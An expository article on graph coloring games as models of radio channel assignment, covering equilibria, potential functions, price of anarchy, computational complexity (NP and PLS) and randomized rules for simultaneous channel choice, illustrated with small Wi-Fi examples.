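# Graph coloring games as models of channel and label choice in networks

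## Channel assignment as a game on a graph

A graph coloring game is a model of a network in which each agent picks one option from a list, and the value of each option depends on what other agents pick, usually the agent's immediate neighbors. Mathematicians call the options colors because graph coloring began with maps, but a color can stand for a radio channel, a time slot, a job skill or membership of a group. Computer scientists and economists use these games to study whether agents in a network without central control eventually stop changing their choices, how long that takes, and how far the result falls short of what a planner could have arranged. The term "graph coloring game" also refers to an unrelated game, the subject of *Structural and computational aspects of majority coloring games* (2026), in which two players take turns coloring the nodes of a graph.

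The standard example comes from radio. A Wi-Fi access point connects nearby phones and laptops to the internet over one channel, a slice of the radio band. In a small case, three access points, A, B and C, are in adjoining flats, so close that any two interfere if they share a channel, and only two channels, 1 and 2, are available. The *conflict graph* has a node for each access point and an edge between any two that would interfere on the same channel, so here it is a triangle. A *coloring* gives each node a channel. An edge is a *conflict* if both its ends have the same channel, and a coloring is *proper* if it has no conflicts.

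The triangle has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 colorings. Two of them put all three access points on the same channel, with three conflicts, and the other six put two on one channel and the third on the other, with one conflict. None is proper, since at least two access points must share a channel. A third channel would make a proper coloring possible, so the *chromatic number* of the triangle, the smallest number of colors that allows a proper coloring, is 3. The usual letters are n for the number of agents, m for the number of edges, Δ for the largest number of neighbors any agent has, and k for the number of colors available. Here n = 3, m = 3, Δ = 2 and k = 2.

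Building the conflict graph of a real place takes more work. Orden, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2018), in *Spectrum graph coloring to improve Wi-Fi channel assignment in a real-world scenario*, modeled one floor of a university building with 26 access points and between 400 and 1,300 simulated users, depending on how many classrooms were busy. A user's device must use the same channel as its access point, so they merged each access point and its devices into a single node, which reduced the graph to 26 nodes. In the finer of their two versions, the weight of each edge is the number of interfering pairs it replaces.

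A graph simplifies interference, because an edge shows only that two transmitters disturb each other. The power of an interfering signal falls with distance, roughly as P/d^γ, where P is the transmitter's power, d is the distance to the disturbed receiver and γ is a number between 2 and 4, and the noise from several weak sources adds up. Aardal, van Hoesel and colleagues (2001), in *Models and Solution Techniques for Frequency Assignment Problems*, point out that most models ignore this combined noise, and that interference between two radio links can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Most coloring games also ignore combined noise and treat interference as equal in both directions.

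### What a single planner has to solve

A phone company that controls all its transmitters faces the *frequency assignment problem*. It must assign each transmitter one or more of the frequencies that transmitter may use, while keeping interference acceptable. Aardal and colleagues trace the problem to the 1960s, when governments charged operators for each frequency, so operators wanted plans that limited both cost and interference.

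Their survey sorts the versions of the problem by the planner's goal, and the three access points illustrate the differences. A *feasible* plan has no forbidden clash, which is impossible here with two channels. *Maximum service* means serving as many transmitters as possible, so with two channels, two access points work and one goes silent. *Minimum order* means using as few different frequencies as possible without a clash, which here is three. *Minimum span* means keeping the range from the lowest to the highest frequency in use as small as possible, so channels 1, 2 and 3 are better than channels 1, 2 and 7. *Minimum interference* means assigning a penalty to each clash and minimizing the total. With two channels and equal penalties, the best plan has one clash.

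If neighbors only have to use different channels, and every transmitter may use every channel, minimum order is the problem of finding the chromatic number. This problem is NP-hard, which means a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

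It is easy to check whether a graph can be colored with two colors. We give any node color 1, its neighbors color 2, their neighbors color 1, and continue until every node is colored or two neighbors clash. The problem becomes hard with three colors. *Introduction to Complexity Theory* (Mouatadid, 2014) gives the standard proof, which turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a graph. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not-c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The proof builds the graph in four steps.

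1. Draw a triangle with nodes True, False and Base. The three need three different colors, which take the same names.
2. For each variable x, add a node for x and a node for not-x, and join both to each other and to Base. One of them must then have the color True and the other False.
3. For "a or b", add a small triangle made of two inner nodes and an output node, and join one inner node to a and the other to b. If a and b are both False, the inner nodes use up True and Base, and the output can only be False. If at least one of them is True, the output can be True as well. A second small triangle combines this output with the third member of the clause.
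4. Join the final output of each clause to Base and to False, so that only True is left for it.

The finished graph has a proper coloring with three colors exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for computing chromatic numbers could therefore quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution, by checking whether this graph's chromatic number is at most 3. Even approximating the chromatic number to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε > 0.

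All of this concerns the worst graphs, which a planner may never encounter. In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission bought back television licenses and moved the remaining stations into fewer channels. Tim Roughgarden, in his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), calls this task graph coloring "in disguise", though the real rules also kept some stations off adjacent channels. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, describe the solver they built for it. The interference graph had 2,990 stations, and a single auction could require tens of thousands of checks on whether one more station would fit. In simulated auctions the solver settled more than 95% of the problems it was given within the short time allowed. The auction rules treated an unsettled case as impossible, which could make the buyback more expensive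 but could not assign clashing channels to two stations. Knowing the graph in advance helped a great deal, because the team could tune their algorithms to it.

### When each transmitter decides for itself

The commission had the whole graph, a lot of computing power and the authority to move a station, but nobody in the three flats has any of these. According to Zehl, Zubow and Wolisz (2017), in *Practical Distributed Channel Assignment in Home Wi-Fi Networks*, companies typically install a central controller that sets the channels of all their access points, but home access points belong to separate owners who want to configure as little as possible. Many home access points used to stay on their factory-set channel. Newer ones pick a channel based on the signals they detect nearby, mostly just once, at set-up or after a reset. Different operators resolve clashes between their access points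 ad hoc or not at all, according to *On Spectrum Sharing Games* (2010).

Without a planner, the main question is which colorings persist once every access point has had the chance to change channels, and the best coloring matters only as a benchmark. Each access point only has to compare k channels, even though finding the best coloring of the whole network may be infeasible.

Each access point is now a *player*, or agent, and its *payoff* measures how well it does in a given coloring. The most common rule, which Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, and Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, both use, counts neighbors on other channels:

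payoff of v in coloring c = number of neighbors w of v with c(w) ≠ c(v).

With A and B on channel 1 and C on channel 2, A and B get 1 each and C gets 2.

A *best response* is the color that gives an agent its highest payoff when the other agents keep their colors. If all three agents use channel 1, A's best response is channel 2, which raises its payoff from 0 to 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a coloring in which no agent can gain by changing only its own color. A's move produces such an equilibrium. If B also switched to channel 2, it would stop conflicting with C but start conflicting with A, so its payoff would stay at 1. All six colorings with one conflict are equilibria for the same reason. The equilibrium after A's move is not strict, in the terms of Kun and colleagues, because B would lose nothing by switching.

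A *potential function* is a number that rises with every improving move, so improving moves must end if the number has an upper limit. Here, the number of edges without a conflict is a potential function. When A leaves the crowded channel, that number rises from 0 to 2. This increase equals A's gain because A's move affects only the edges that end at A.

*Social welfare* is the sum of all payoffs. Each edge without a conflict adds one to the payoff at both of its ends, so welfare is twice the number of such edges. In the split coloring it is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. When penalties are equal, the colorings that minimize interference are therefore the same ones that maximize welfare.

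The *price of anarchy* is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means that no welfare is lost. For the three access points it is 4/4 = 1, because no planner could do better with two channels. With four access points it can be higher. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring in which each interferes only with the two next to it, with A and B on channel 1 and C and D on channel 2. Each access point has one neighbor on its own channel and one on the other, so none gains by switching alone, and welfare is 4. Alternating the channels around the ring would give 8. No equilibrium on the ring has welfare below 4, so the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2.

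A *coalition deviation* is a joint change of colors by a group in which every member strictly gains while everyone outside the group keeps their color. If A, B and C are all on channel 1, A and B could move to channel 2 together and raise their payoffs from 0 to 1, although either would gain more by moving alone. No group can deviate from the split coloring, because C already has the highest possible payoff and two channels are too few for A and B to differ from each other and from C.

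### The choices that separate the models

Papers on coloring games share this basic setup but differ in most other respects, including how they define the payoff. *A note on the network coloring game* (2021) gives an agent 1 if no neighbor has its color and 0 otherwise. *Price of Anarchy for Graph Coloring Games with Concave Payoff* (Kliemann, Shirazi Sheykhdarabadi and Srivastav, 2015) lets the payoff depend on how far apart two channels are, and reviews two other rules. Under the first, proposed by Panagopoulou and Spirakis in 2008, an agent with a conflict gets nothing, and any other agent gets the number of agents in the whole network that share its color. This favors proper colorings with few colors. Under the second, Apt and colleagues (2014) instead rewarded agents for matching their neighbors, as when people want compatible software. These rules lead to quite different assessments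 of the split coloring of the three access points.

| Payoff rule | A and B on channel 1, C on channel 2 | All three on channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbors on another channel | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 if no neighbor shares the channel, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 if a neighbor shares the channel, otherwise the number of agents on it | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Number of neighbors on the same channel | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

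The second and third rules agree here only because every access point is a neighbor of every other. In a larger network, agents that do not interfere can share a channel, and the third rule rewards them for it.

Interference can also run one way. Suppose access point B disturbs A, C disturbs B, and A disturbs C, but never the reverse. With two channels, at least one access point always shares a channel with the one that disturbs it and gains by switching, so no assignment is stable. Kun and colleagues use this cycle as their example of a game that has no equilibrium in which each agent keeps a single color.

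If the number of colors, k, is below the chromatic number, some conflict is unavoidable. If k is at least Δ + 1, every agent can always find a channel that none of its neighbors uses, because Δ neighbors can occupy at most Δ channels. For values of k from the chromatic number to Δ, a proper coloring exists, but agents can get stuck before reaching it, as on the ring of four with two channels. Some models let each agent choose only from its own list of colors. Radio transmitters can face similar limits, since one near a national border may have fewer frequencies available.

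The potential function argument assumes that agents move one at a time, and agents that move simultaneously may never settle. If all three access points start on channel 1 and revise at the same moment, each finds channel 2 empty, so all three move there, and at the next step all three move back. Adding a third channel does not necessarily fix this. With A and B on channel 1 and C on channel 2, A and B both find only channel 3 free and move there together, then find only channel 1 free and move back. *A note on the network coloring game* gives the triangle with three colors as an example where greedy players may never reach an equilibrium.

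Models also differ in what agents can observe. In many, an agent knows only its neighbors' current colors. Zehl and colleagues let home access points share traffic information over the internet with neighbors up to two steps away. In their demonstration, four access points with 10, 3, 2 and 1 active devices had three channels available. The two busiest each got their own channel, and the other two shared the third. An access point that only counted its neighbors could not have told which ones were busy.

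The last choice is how many agents may move together. A coloring is a *q-strong equilibrium* if no coalition of at most q agents can profitably deviate. With q = 1 this is the Nash equilibrium, and with q = n it is a *strong equilibrium*, which *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (2018) examines for the payoff that counts neighbors on other channels. Allowing even two agents to move together can rule out a Nash equilibrium. On the ring of four, with A and B on channel 1 and C and D on channel 2, no access point gains by moving alone, but if B and C swap channels, the channels alternate around the ring and no conflicts remain.

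## Avoiding neighbors' channels when agents move one at a time

In the basic coloring game, an agent's payoff is the number of its neighbors with other colors, which is the most common payoff rule. In the weighted version, every edge has a positive weight, such as the strength of the interference between two transmitters, and an agent's payoff is the total weight of its edges to neighbors with other colors. Kun and colleagues call this an anti-coordination game. Other researchers call it the *max-k-cut game*, after the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups, or the *cut game* when k = 2. Agents take turns in any order, and an agent changes color only if doing so raises its payoff.

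### Why improving moves run out

The number of edges without a conflict, Φ for short, is a potential function on every graph, as it was on the triangle. Suppose agent v switches from color a to color b, which affects only v's own edges. Those to neighbors with color a stop being conflicts, and those to neighbors with color b become conflicts. Both Φ and v's payoff therefore change by the same amount, the number of v's neighbors with color a minus the number with color b:

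Φ(after) − Φ(before) = v's payoff after − v's payoff before.

Because the two changes are equal, Φ is an *exact* potential function. In the unweighted game, every improving move raises Φ by at least 1, and Φ always lies between 0 and m, so the agents reach an equilibrium after at most m improving moves. This limit holds for any order of moves and any number of colors. Even if all 26 access points on the university floor that Orden and colleagues modeled interfered with each other, m would be only 325.

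Kun and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm. As long as some agent has more neighbors of its own color than of some other color, they switch that agent to the color rarest among its neighbors. When no such agent is left, the coloring is an equilibrium.

Colorings with the highest possible Φ are also equilibria, because no agent can raise Φ further by moving alone. This argument doesn't extend to joint moves because, as Gogoi points out, every member of a coalition can gain without any rise in Φ if outsiders lose.

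If the edges have weights, Φ is the total weight of the edges without a conflict, and the same equation holds. Improving moves still end, because each one raises Φ, so none of the k^n colorings can occur twice. But the limit of m moves no longer applies, and this argument only limits the number of moves to k^n, which is very large.

### How much a stable coloring can lose

A short averaging argument limits the damage. Suppose an agent has d neighbors. They are spread over k colors, so at least one color occurs on no more than d/k of them. By picking that color the agent gets at least d − d/k, which is (k−1)/k of the most it could ever get. In an equilibrium every agent already has at least this much, since otherwise it would switch. Adding up the neighbors of all agents counts each edge twice, so welfare in any equilibrium is at least 2m(k−1)/k. No coloring has welfare above 2m, and therefore

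price of anarchy ≤ k/(k−1).

The limit is 2 with two channels, 1.5 with three and 1.1 with eleven. Kliemann and colleagues credit it to Martin Hoefer, who proved it in 2007. The argument also works for weighted edges, with d as the total weight of an agent's edges, but it does not directly apply to payoffs that depend on how far apart two channels are.

The ring of four access points with two channels shows that the limit is exact for k = 2. The ring has 16 colorings, of three kinds besides the one where everybody agrees:

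| Coloring of A, B, C, D | How many | Edges without a conflict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one channel | 2 | 0 | Any access point gains 2 by switching |
| Three on one channel, one on the other | 8 | 2 | The one opposite the odd one out gains 2 by switching |
| Two neighbors on each channel (such as 1, 1, 2, 2) | 4 | 2 | Nobody gains by switching |
| Alternating | 2 | 4 | Everybody would lose by switching |

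A ring of four access points with two channels has 16 colorings. Twelve of them either alternate already or lead to an alternating coloring through improving moves. The other four are equilibria with half the maximum welfare. If each access point starts on a random channel, the ring therefore ends up in a bad equilibrium a quarter of the time, and expected welfare is 7 out of a possible 8. The price of anarchy reflects only the worst case, where welfare is 4.

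Kun and colleagues extend the example to any number of colors. They take two groups of k agents in which all members of a group interfere with each other, assign all k colors within each group, and connect each agent to the agent of the same color in the other group. Every agent then has exactly one neighbor of each color, including its own, so no agent gains by switching. If one group shifts its colors by one, all conflicts disappear. For k = 3, the graph has nine edges, and welfare is 12 in the bad equilibrium and 18 in the good one.

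The loss can be this large even in networks that need only two colors. Kliemann and colleagues note that Hoefer's bound is exact even on bipartite graphs, in which the nodes form two groups and all edges run between the groups. Suppose each group has k agents and each agent interferes with everybody in the other group. Giving each group its own color would avoid every conflict. But if each group uses all k colors, one per agent, every agent again has one neighbor of each color and nobody moves. In both constructions each agent has exactly k neighbors, so one more color would give every agent a free one.

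A planner can guarantee more than half of the best welfare without solving an NP-hard problem exactly. For two colors, Goemans and Williamson's 1995 method quickly finds a coloring with about 0.878 of the largest possible number of conflict-free edges. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) explains that no fast method can guarantee a larger share on all graphs if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to approximate certain puzzles with two-variable constraints, and OpenAI released a proof of it in 2026. When no agent has more than Δ neighbors, the planner can gain a little more, roughly 1/Δ. Earlier algorithms for such graphs obtained their gain by switching nodes that shared a color with most of their neighbors, as a selfish agent would.

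This suggests an easy way to combine planning with free choice. A planner could assign the starting channels by the Goemans–Williamson method and then let the agents choose freely. Improving moves only raise Φ, so by this measure the equilibrium they reach is at least as good as the starting coloring. Computing many equilibria and picking the best would be harder. *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) proves that finding multiple stable two-colorings is NP-hard.

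### When indifferent agents might drift

The bad equilibrium on the ring lasts only because indifferent agents stay where they are. With A and B on channel 1 and C and D on channel 2, A loses nothing by switching to channel 2. If A switches, D shares a channel with both neighbors and moves to channel 1, which makes the channels alternate. In the alternating coloring, any access point that switched would lose its whole payoff.

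A coloring is *strictly stable* if every agent would lose by switching channels. Some graphs have no such coloring, such as the triangle with two channels. Kun and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graph has a strictly stable coloring with k channels is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2.

The proof for three colors starts with any graph without isolated nodes and adds a helper node for each edge, joined to both ends. If the two ends of an edge have the same color, the helper can choose between two equally good colors, so the coloring is not strictly stable. A strictly stable coloring must therefore give the two ends of every original edge different colors. Conversely, any proper three-coloring of the original graph leaves exactly one free color for each helper, and every agent then has neighbors of both other colors and none of its own. The enlarged graph therefore has a strictly stable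 coloring exactly when the original graph has a proper three-coloring, which is NP-complete to decide. For k > 3 colors, the same argument works with a group of k − 2 helpers on each edge. For two colors, Kun and colleagues build a graph from a 3-SAT instance.

A strictly stable coloring doesn't always have the highest welfare, either. Kun and colleagues draw a graph on which a strictly stable two-coloring has welfare 40. The best coloring has welfare 42, but it isn't strictly stable because it leaves some agent indifferent.

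### Agents that ignore small gains

Changing channels can interrupt a connection, so an access point might reasonably stay on a channel that is slightly worse than another. In *On the Performance of Mildly Greedy Players in k-Coloring Games*, Bilò, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) study agents that move only if their payoff rises by a factor of more than 1 + ε, for some ε ≥ 0. With ε = 0.2, an agent ignores any gain of 20% or less. A coloring in which no such agent would move is a *(1+ε)-approximate equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium when ε = 0.

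Bilò and colleagues found that the worst approximate equilibrium has at least

(k−1) / ((k−1)ε + k)

of the best welfare, and that no better guarantee is possible for any k and ε. Inverted, this gives a price of anarchy of k/(k−1) + ε, so reluctance adds exactly ε to the old limit. They prove it with linear programming, but averaging also works. Let d be the total weight of an agent's edges and u its payoff. If we add up what the agent would get from each of the k − 1 other colors, the total is (k−1)d − u, because each edge to a neighbor of another color drops out once. None of these alternatives is worth more than (1+ε)u, so (k−1)(1+ε)u ≥ (k−1)d − u. Solving for u gives the share above for each agent, and hence for all of them together.

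For two colors, their worst case is again the ring of four, now with unequal weights. Let ε = 0.5. A and B are on channel 1, and C and D are on channel 2. The conflicting edges, A–B and C–D, each weigh 1.5, while B–C and D–A each weigh 1. Every access point has a payoff of 1 and could get 1.5 by switching, which is not quite enough to make it move. Only 2 of the total weight of 5 is free of conflict, so the price of anarchy is 2.5.

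If agents have time to settle, reluctance can only weaken the guarantee, but this changes when each agent gets just one turn. In what Bilò and colleagues call a *one-round walk*, the agents start from any coloring and take one turn each in a fixed order, either staying or moving to their best color. Earlier research had found that with two colors, agents who take every gain, however small, can end up with a share of the best welfare arbitrarily close to zero.

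For example, five transmitters in a row all start on channel 1, and the four edges along the row have weights 10, 11, 12 and 13.

- **Agents that take any gain.** Transmitter 1 moves to channel 2 and gets 10. Transmitter 2 then has a payoff of 10 and could have 11 by avoiding transmitter 3 instead, so it also moves to channel 2 and wipes out transmitter 1's gain. Transmitters 3 and 4 do the same for gains of 1 each. Transmitter 5 stays put. The first four are now all on channel 2, and only the last edge, with weight 13 out of 46, is free of conflict.
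- **Agents that ignore gains of 20% or less.** Transmitter 1 moves as before, but transmitter 2 does not move for an increase from 10 to 11. Transmitter 3 still conflicts with both neighbors and moves to channel 2, which raises its payoff from 0 to 23. Transmitter 4 stays and transmitter 5 moves. The channels alternate, and the whole weight of 46 is free of conflict.

The eager agents do even worse on a longer row with smaller steps between the weights, since only the last edge survives. They waste their single turn on moves that barely raise Φ. Too much reluctance is also harmful, because agents then tolerate serious conflicts. With two colors, the guaranteed share after one round is the smaller of 1/(2+ε) and 2ε/((1+ε)(2+ε)). It peaks at 1/3 when ε = 1, which means agents move only if doing so more than doubles their payoff.

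With more colors the first round is less dangerous. Bilò and colleagues proved that eager agents are then sure of a share of (k−2)/k, and they constructed networks that come as close to this share as one likes. The advantage of reluctance also shrinks quickly, at least in the guarantees they could prove:

| Colors | Worst equilibrium | Worst result after one round, any gain accepted | Best proven guarantee after one round, with a suitable ε |
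|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.33, at ε = 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.37, at ε ≈ 0.71 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.502, at ε ≈ 0.58 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0.60, no improvement |

All entries are shares of the best welfare. For three or more colors and small positive ε, nobody has shown that the guarantees in the last column are the best possible, so reluctance may help more than the table shows.

### When weights make the wait very long

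Stopping after one round is crude, but with unequal weights the agents may need an impractical number of rounds to reach an equilibrium. An improving move can raise Φ by only a tiny fraction of the total weight, so even weights with only a few dozen digits could allow an astronomical number of such moves.

Whether a cleverer method could find an equilibrium quickly is a question about *PLS* (polynomial local search), a class of problems that Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2022) describes a problem as being in PLS if it is easy to produce a starting solution and, for any solution, easy either to find a better neighboring solution or to confirm that there is none. In the coloring game, the solutions are colorings, and two colorings are neighbors if they differ in one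 agent's color. If we draw an arrow from each coloring to every better neighbor, the arrows never form a loop, so at least one coloring has no arrow leaving it. Such colorings are the equilibria, but there are k^n colorings in total, too many to search.

A problem is *PLS-complete* if it belongs to PLS and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding an equilibrium of the weighted game is PLS-complete, even with two colors. Their proof also shows, without relying on any unproven assumption, that some networks have starting colorings from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

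How many neighbors an agent needs before this can happen is almost settled. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, review the results for two colors:

| Most neighbors of any agent | Longest wait with improving moves | Finding an equilibrium by any method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most proportional to n² | Easy |
| 4 | Exponential from some starts, in every order | Not known to be PLS-complete |
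| 5 | Exponential from some starts, in every order | PLS-complete |

*Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) proves PLS-completeness at five neighbors. For four neighbors, Monien and Tscheuschner built a family of networks whose size grows in proportion to N, where some agent has to switch 2^(N+1) times before everybody settles.

Agents moving one at a time can take impractically long to settle even when the best outcome is easy to compute, as Heimann and colleagues show with a related game. Their agents stand in a row and have five options each. Each edge has its own table of payoffs for every pair of options, rather than simply rewarding different choices. They chose the tables so that at each step exactly one agent can improve, in exactly one way. Adding two agents to the row doubles the number of moves and adds seven more, and a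 row of 41 agents needs 8,388,601 moves to settle. Yet a computer can quickly find the best outcome for the whole row by working from one end to the other.

Adding colors removes the difficulty once k is at least Δ + 1, so that there are more colors than any agent has neighbors. An agent that makes a best response then moves to a color that none of its neighbors has. No neighbor will later move onto that color, since each of them can also find a free one. Every agent therefore moves at most once, whatever the weights. With fewer colors, the problem can still be hard. Giannakopoulos and colleagues show that for every k ≥ 2 it is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PLS, even on networks where no agent has more than k + 3 neighbors.

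In practice these moves work well. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) describes switching one node at a time as a simple but successful way to find large cuts. One explanation is that the bad networks need very precisely tuned weights. *Smoothed analysis* tests this idea: an adversary picks the network and its weights, random noise then disturbs each weight slightly, and researchers calculate the expected number of moves. Giannakopoulos and colleagues found that for two colors it is at most proportional to

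2^Δ · n · m² · φ,

where φ limits how concentrated the noise may be, so a larger φ means less noise. With more colors, 3^Δ replaces 2^Δ, and k itself does not appear. The bound holds for any starting coloring and any order of moves. It is polynomial as long as the number of neighbors grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

For networks with more neighbors, the known bounds are weaker. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved a limit of φ·n^O(√log n) for two colors on any graph, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a polynomial limit for two and three colors when every agent interferes with every other. Measured signal strengths are noisy, so an access point is unlikely to meet the finely balanced weights that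 the exponential examples require. However, these theorems assume that the noise is independent from edge to edge, which may not be true of interference in a real building.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Another response to PLS-completeness is to settle for an approximate equilibrium. In a *ρ-approximate equilibrium*, no agent can raise its payoff by a factor of more than ρ, so ρ corresponds to the factor 1 + ε for the reluctant agents. For two colors, Caragiannis and Jiang (2022) explain in *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* that two obvious ways to find such an equilibrium quickly both fail.

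Even if agents move only for gains above the factor ρ, the sequence of moves can be exponentially long when ρ is small, as Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna showed in 2010. An agent whose edges weigh almost nothing can triple its payoff while Φ hardly changes. Starting from a coloring with a high Φ does not guarantee a short sequence either. A coloring can keep 99.9% of the total weight free of conflict and still leave one lightly connected agent on the same channel as all its neighbors. That agent has a payoff of zero, so any improvement exceeds the factor ρ, however large ρ is.

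The methods that work control which agents can move at each stage. They sort the agents into blocks by the total weight of their edges and go from the heaviest block to the lightest. In each phase, only two successive blocks may move. Agents in the heavier block move only if this improves their payoff by more than a factor of about 3, while agents in the lighter block move for almost any gain. At the end of the phase, the heavier block's colors become final, and the lighter block becomes the heavier of the two in the next phase. Its agents have already made most of their worthwhile moves, so they make few more and hardly affect the agents whose colors are final.

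Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014), in *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria*, showed that a polynomial-length sequence of improving moves leads from any starting coloring to an approximate equilibrium. The best approximation factor stayed at 3 until Caragiannis and Jiang reduced it to 2.7371. Instead of having the lighter agents move individually, they had whole sets of agents switch together, and found these sets with a vector optimization similar to the Goemans–Williamson method.

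A factor of 2.7371 gives only weak stability, since an agent may still be able to more than double its payoff by switching. The guarantee on welfare is also weak, at least 1/(1 + 2.7371), or about 27%, of the best possible. A planner who cares mainly about interference would do better to compute a good cut directly. The scheme also needs somebody to sort the agents, schedule their moves and compute the joint switches, and neighbors in a block of flats have nobody to do this. The short sequences of Caragiannis and colleagues are evidence that a quick route to near-stability exists, but uncoordinated neighbors may not take it.

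### When interference runs one way

Every result so far depends on an edge being worth the same to the agents at both ends. If access point B disturbs A but A does not disturb B, we can draw an arrow from A to B, and A's payoff counts only the arrows that leave it. Suppose A has one outgoing arrow and three incoming ones. By switching channels, A may gain 1 but create conflicts for the three agents whose arrows point to it. The number of arrows without a conflict then falls while A's payoff rises, so that number is no longer a potential function.

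The cycle of three access points showed that such a network may have no equilibrium with two channels. Arrows can also represent an agent's wish to match another. When there are two colors and u wants to match v, Kun and colleagues insert a go-between, with an arrow from u to the go-between and another from the go-between to v. The go-between takes the color that v does not have, and u avoids the go-between by taking v's color. If v wants to avoid u, the two keep changing colors forever. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) likewise reports that networks mixing agents who want to match with agents who want to differ may have no equilibrium.

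Kun and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with one-way interference has an equilibrium is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2. Their proof for two colors uses the cycle of three as a component that stays unstable unless an outside agent steadies it. They start from an ordinary graph with an even number of nodes and a question that Bazgan and colleagues had already proved NP-complete: can the nodes split into two halves of equal size so that each node has at least as many neighbors in the other half as in its own? They turn each edge into two arrows, one in each direction, and add three pieces:

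- two agents, u and v, each with arrows to the other and to every node of the graph;
- an agent w with a single arrow, to v;
- a cycle of three agents, one of which also has arrows to u and w.

If the graph has such a split, the two halves take different colors. Agents u and v then have equally many nodes of each color to avoid, so they can settle on different colors, and w, avoiding v, takes the color of u. The cycle member with the extra arrows now has two arrows to agents of that color, u and w, and only one other arrow. It therefore stays on the opposite color, and the rest of the cycle settles around it. If the graph has no such split, any stable coloring of its nodes uses one color more often than the other. Both u and v avoid the more common color, and w, avoiding v, takes it. The extra arrows then lead to agents of different colors and cancel out, so the cycle never settles.

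Here too, the usual fallback is an approximate equilibrium. *Digraph k-Coloring Games* (D'Ascenzo, D'Emidio, Flammini and Monaco, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024) gives three algorithms for unweighted networks. The first needs at least three colors and quickly finds a coloring in which no agent can multiply its payoff by more than the largest number of outgoing arrows at any agent. This only requires each agent with outgoing arrows to avoid the color of at least one of its neighbors, since a payoff of 1 can never grow by a larger factor. The second achieves a constant factor, but only if every agent has enough outgoing arrows. The third gets within a factor of 1 + ε of a true equilibrium, for ε as small as desired, if the number of colors can grow in proportion to log(n)/ε. Radio bands have a fixed number of channels, so this guarantee is more useful for time slots or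 other labels that a network can add freely.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In a 2022 conference version of the work, they reported that agents quickly reached exact equilibria in almost all instances that arise in practice, even without coordination. The NP-completeness proof relies on a network in which a fragile cycle depends on an exact balance elsewhere. Such networks seem to be rare, but an operator still cannot know in advance that a particular network will converge.

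## Choosing at the same time with only local information

In the games so far, agents take turns, so an agent that moves can rely on its neighbors staying put. But nobody arranges turns for access points in separate flats. In the *network coloring game*, all agents choose colors at the same time in each round. Each agent sees only the colors its neighbors chose in the last round, and agents cannot send each other messages. An agent gets 1 if no neighbor has its color and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many neighbors share it. Kearns, Suri and Montfort introduced the game in 2006 for an experiment with people.

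An agent is *settled* if no neighbor has its color. If all agents are settled, the coloring is proper, and it is an equilibrium because every agent has the highest possible payoff. Researchers look for one rule that every agent can follow to reach a proper coloring on any network, with as few colors as possible.

### Why the rule has to be random

Suppose two access points interfere with each other and both start on channel 1. Under any shared rule without randomness, they will always choose the same channel, because they start in the same state and receive the same information. This is also why the three access points on the triangle kept switching together. Tests that place language models on symmetric rings pose the same difficulty.

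The two access points can break the symmetry by each flipping a coin to choose between channels 1 and 2. They end up on different channels with probability 1/2 in every round, so they need two rounds on average. The remaining problem is to ensure that agents always have options to randomize over and that agents still searching do not disturb those that have settled.

### The Greedy rule

Chaudhuri, Chung and Jamall proposed the first such rule in 2008. *A note on the network coloring game* calls it the *Greedy strategy*. After each round, every agent does the following:

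1. It compares its color with those of its neighbors.
2. If no neighbor has the same color, it keeps its color in all later rounds.
3. If some neighbor does, it lists the colors that no neighbor has just used and picks one of them at random, each with the same probability.

Under this rule, settled agents stay settled because their neighbors can see their color and never pick it, so the number of settled agents never falls. The rule requires k ≥ Δ + 2 colors, which gives every unsettled agent at least two colors on its list.

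Chaudhuri, Chung and Jamall proved that, for any starting coloring and any small δ > 0, all agents are settled within

C · log(n/δ) rounds, with C = 1050e⁹,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm means that the limit grows very slowly with the size of the network. But C is about 8.5 million, so for 1,000 agents and δ = 0.01 the limit is about 98 million rounds.

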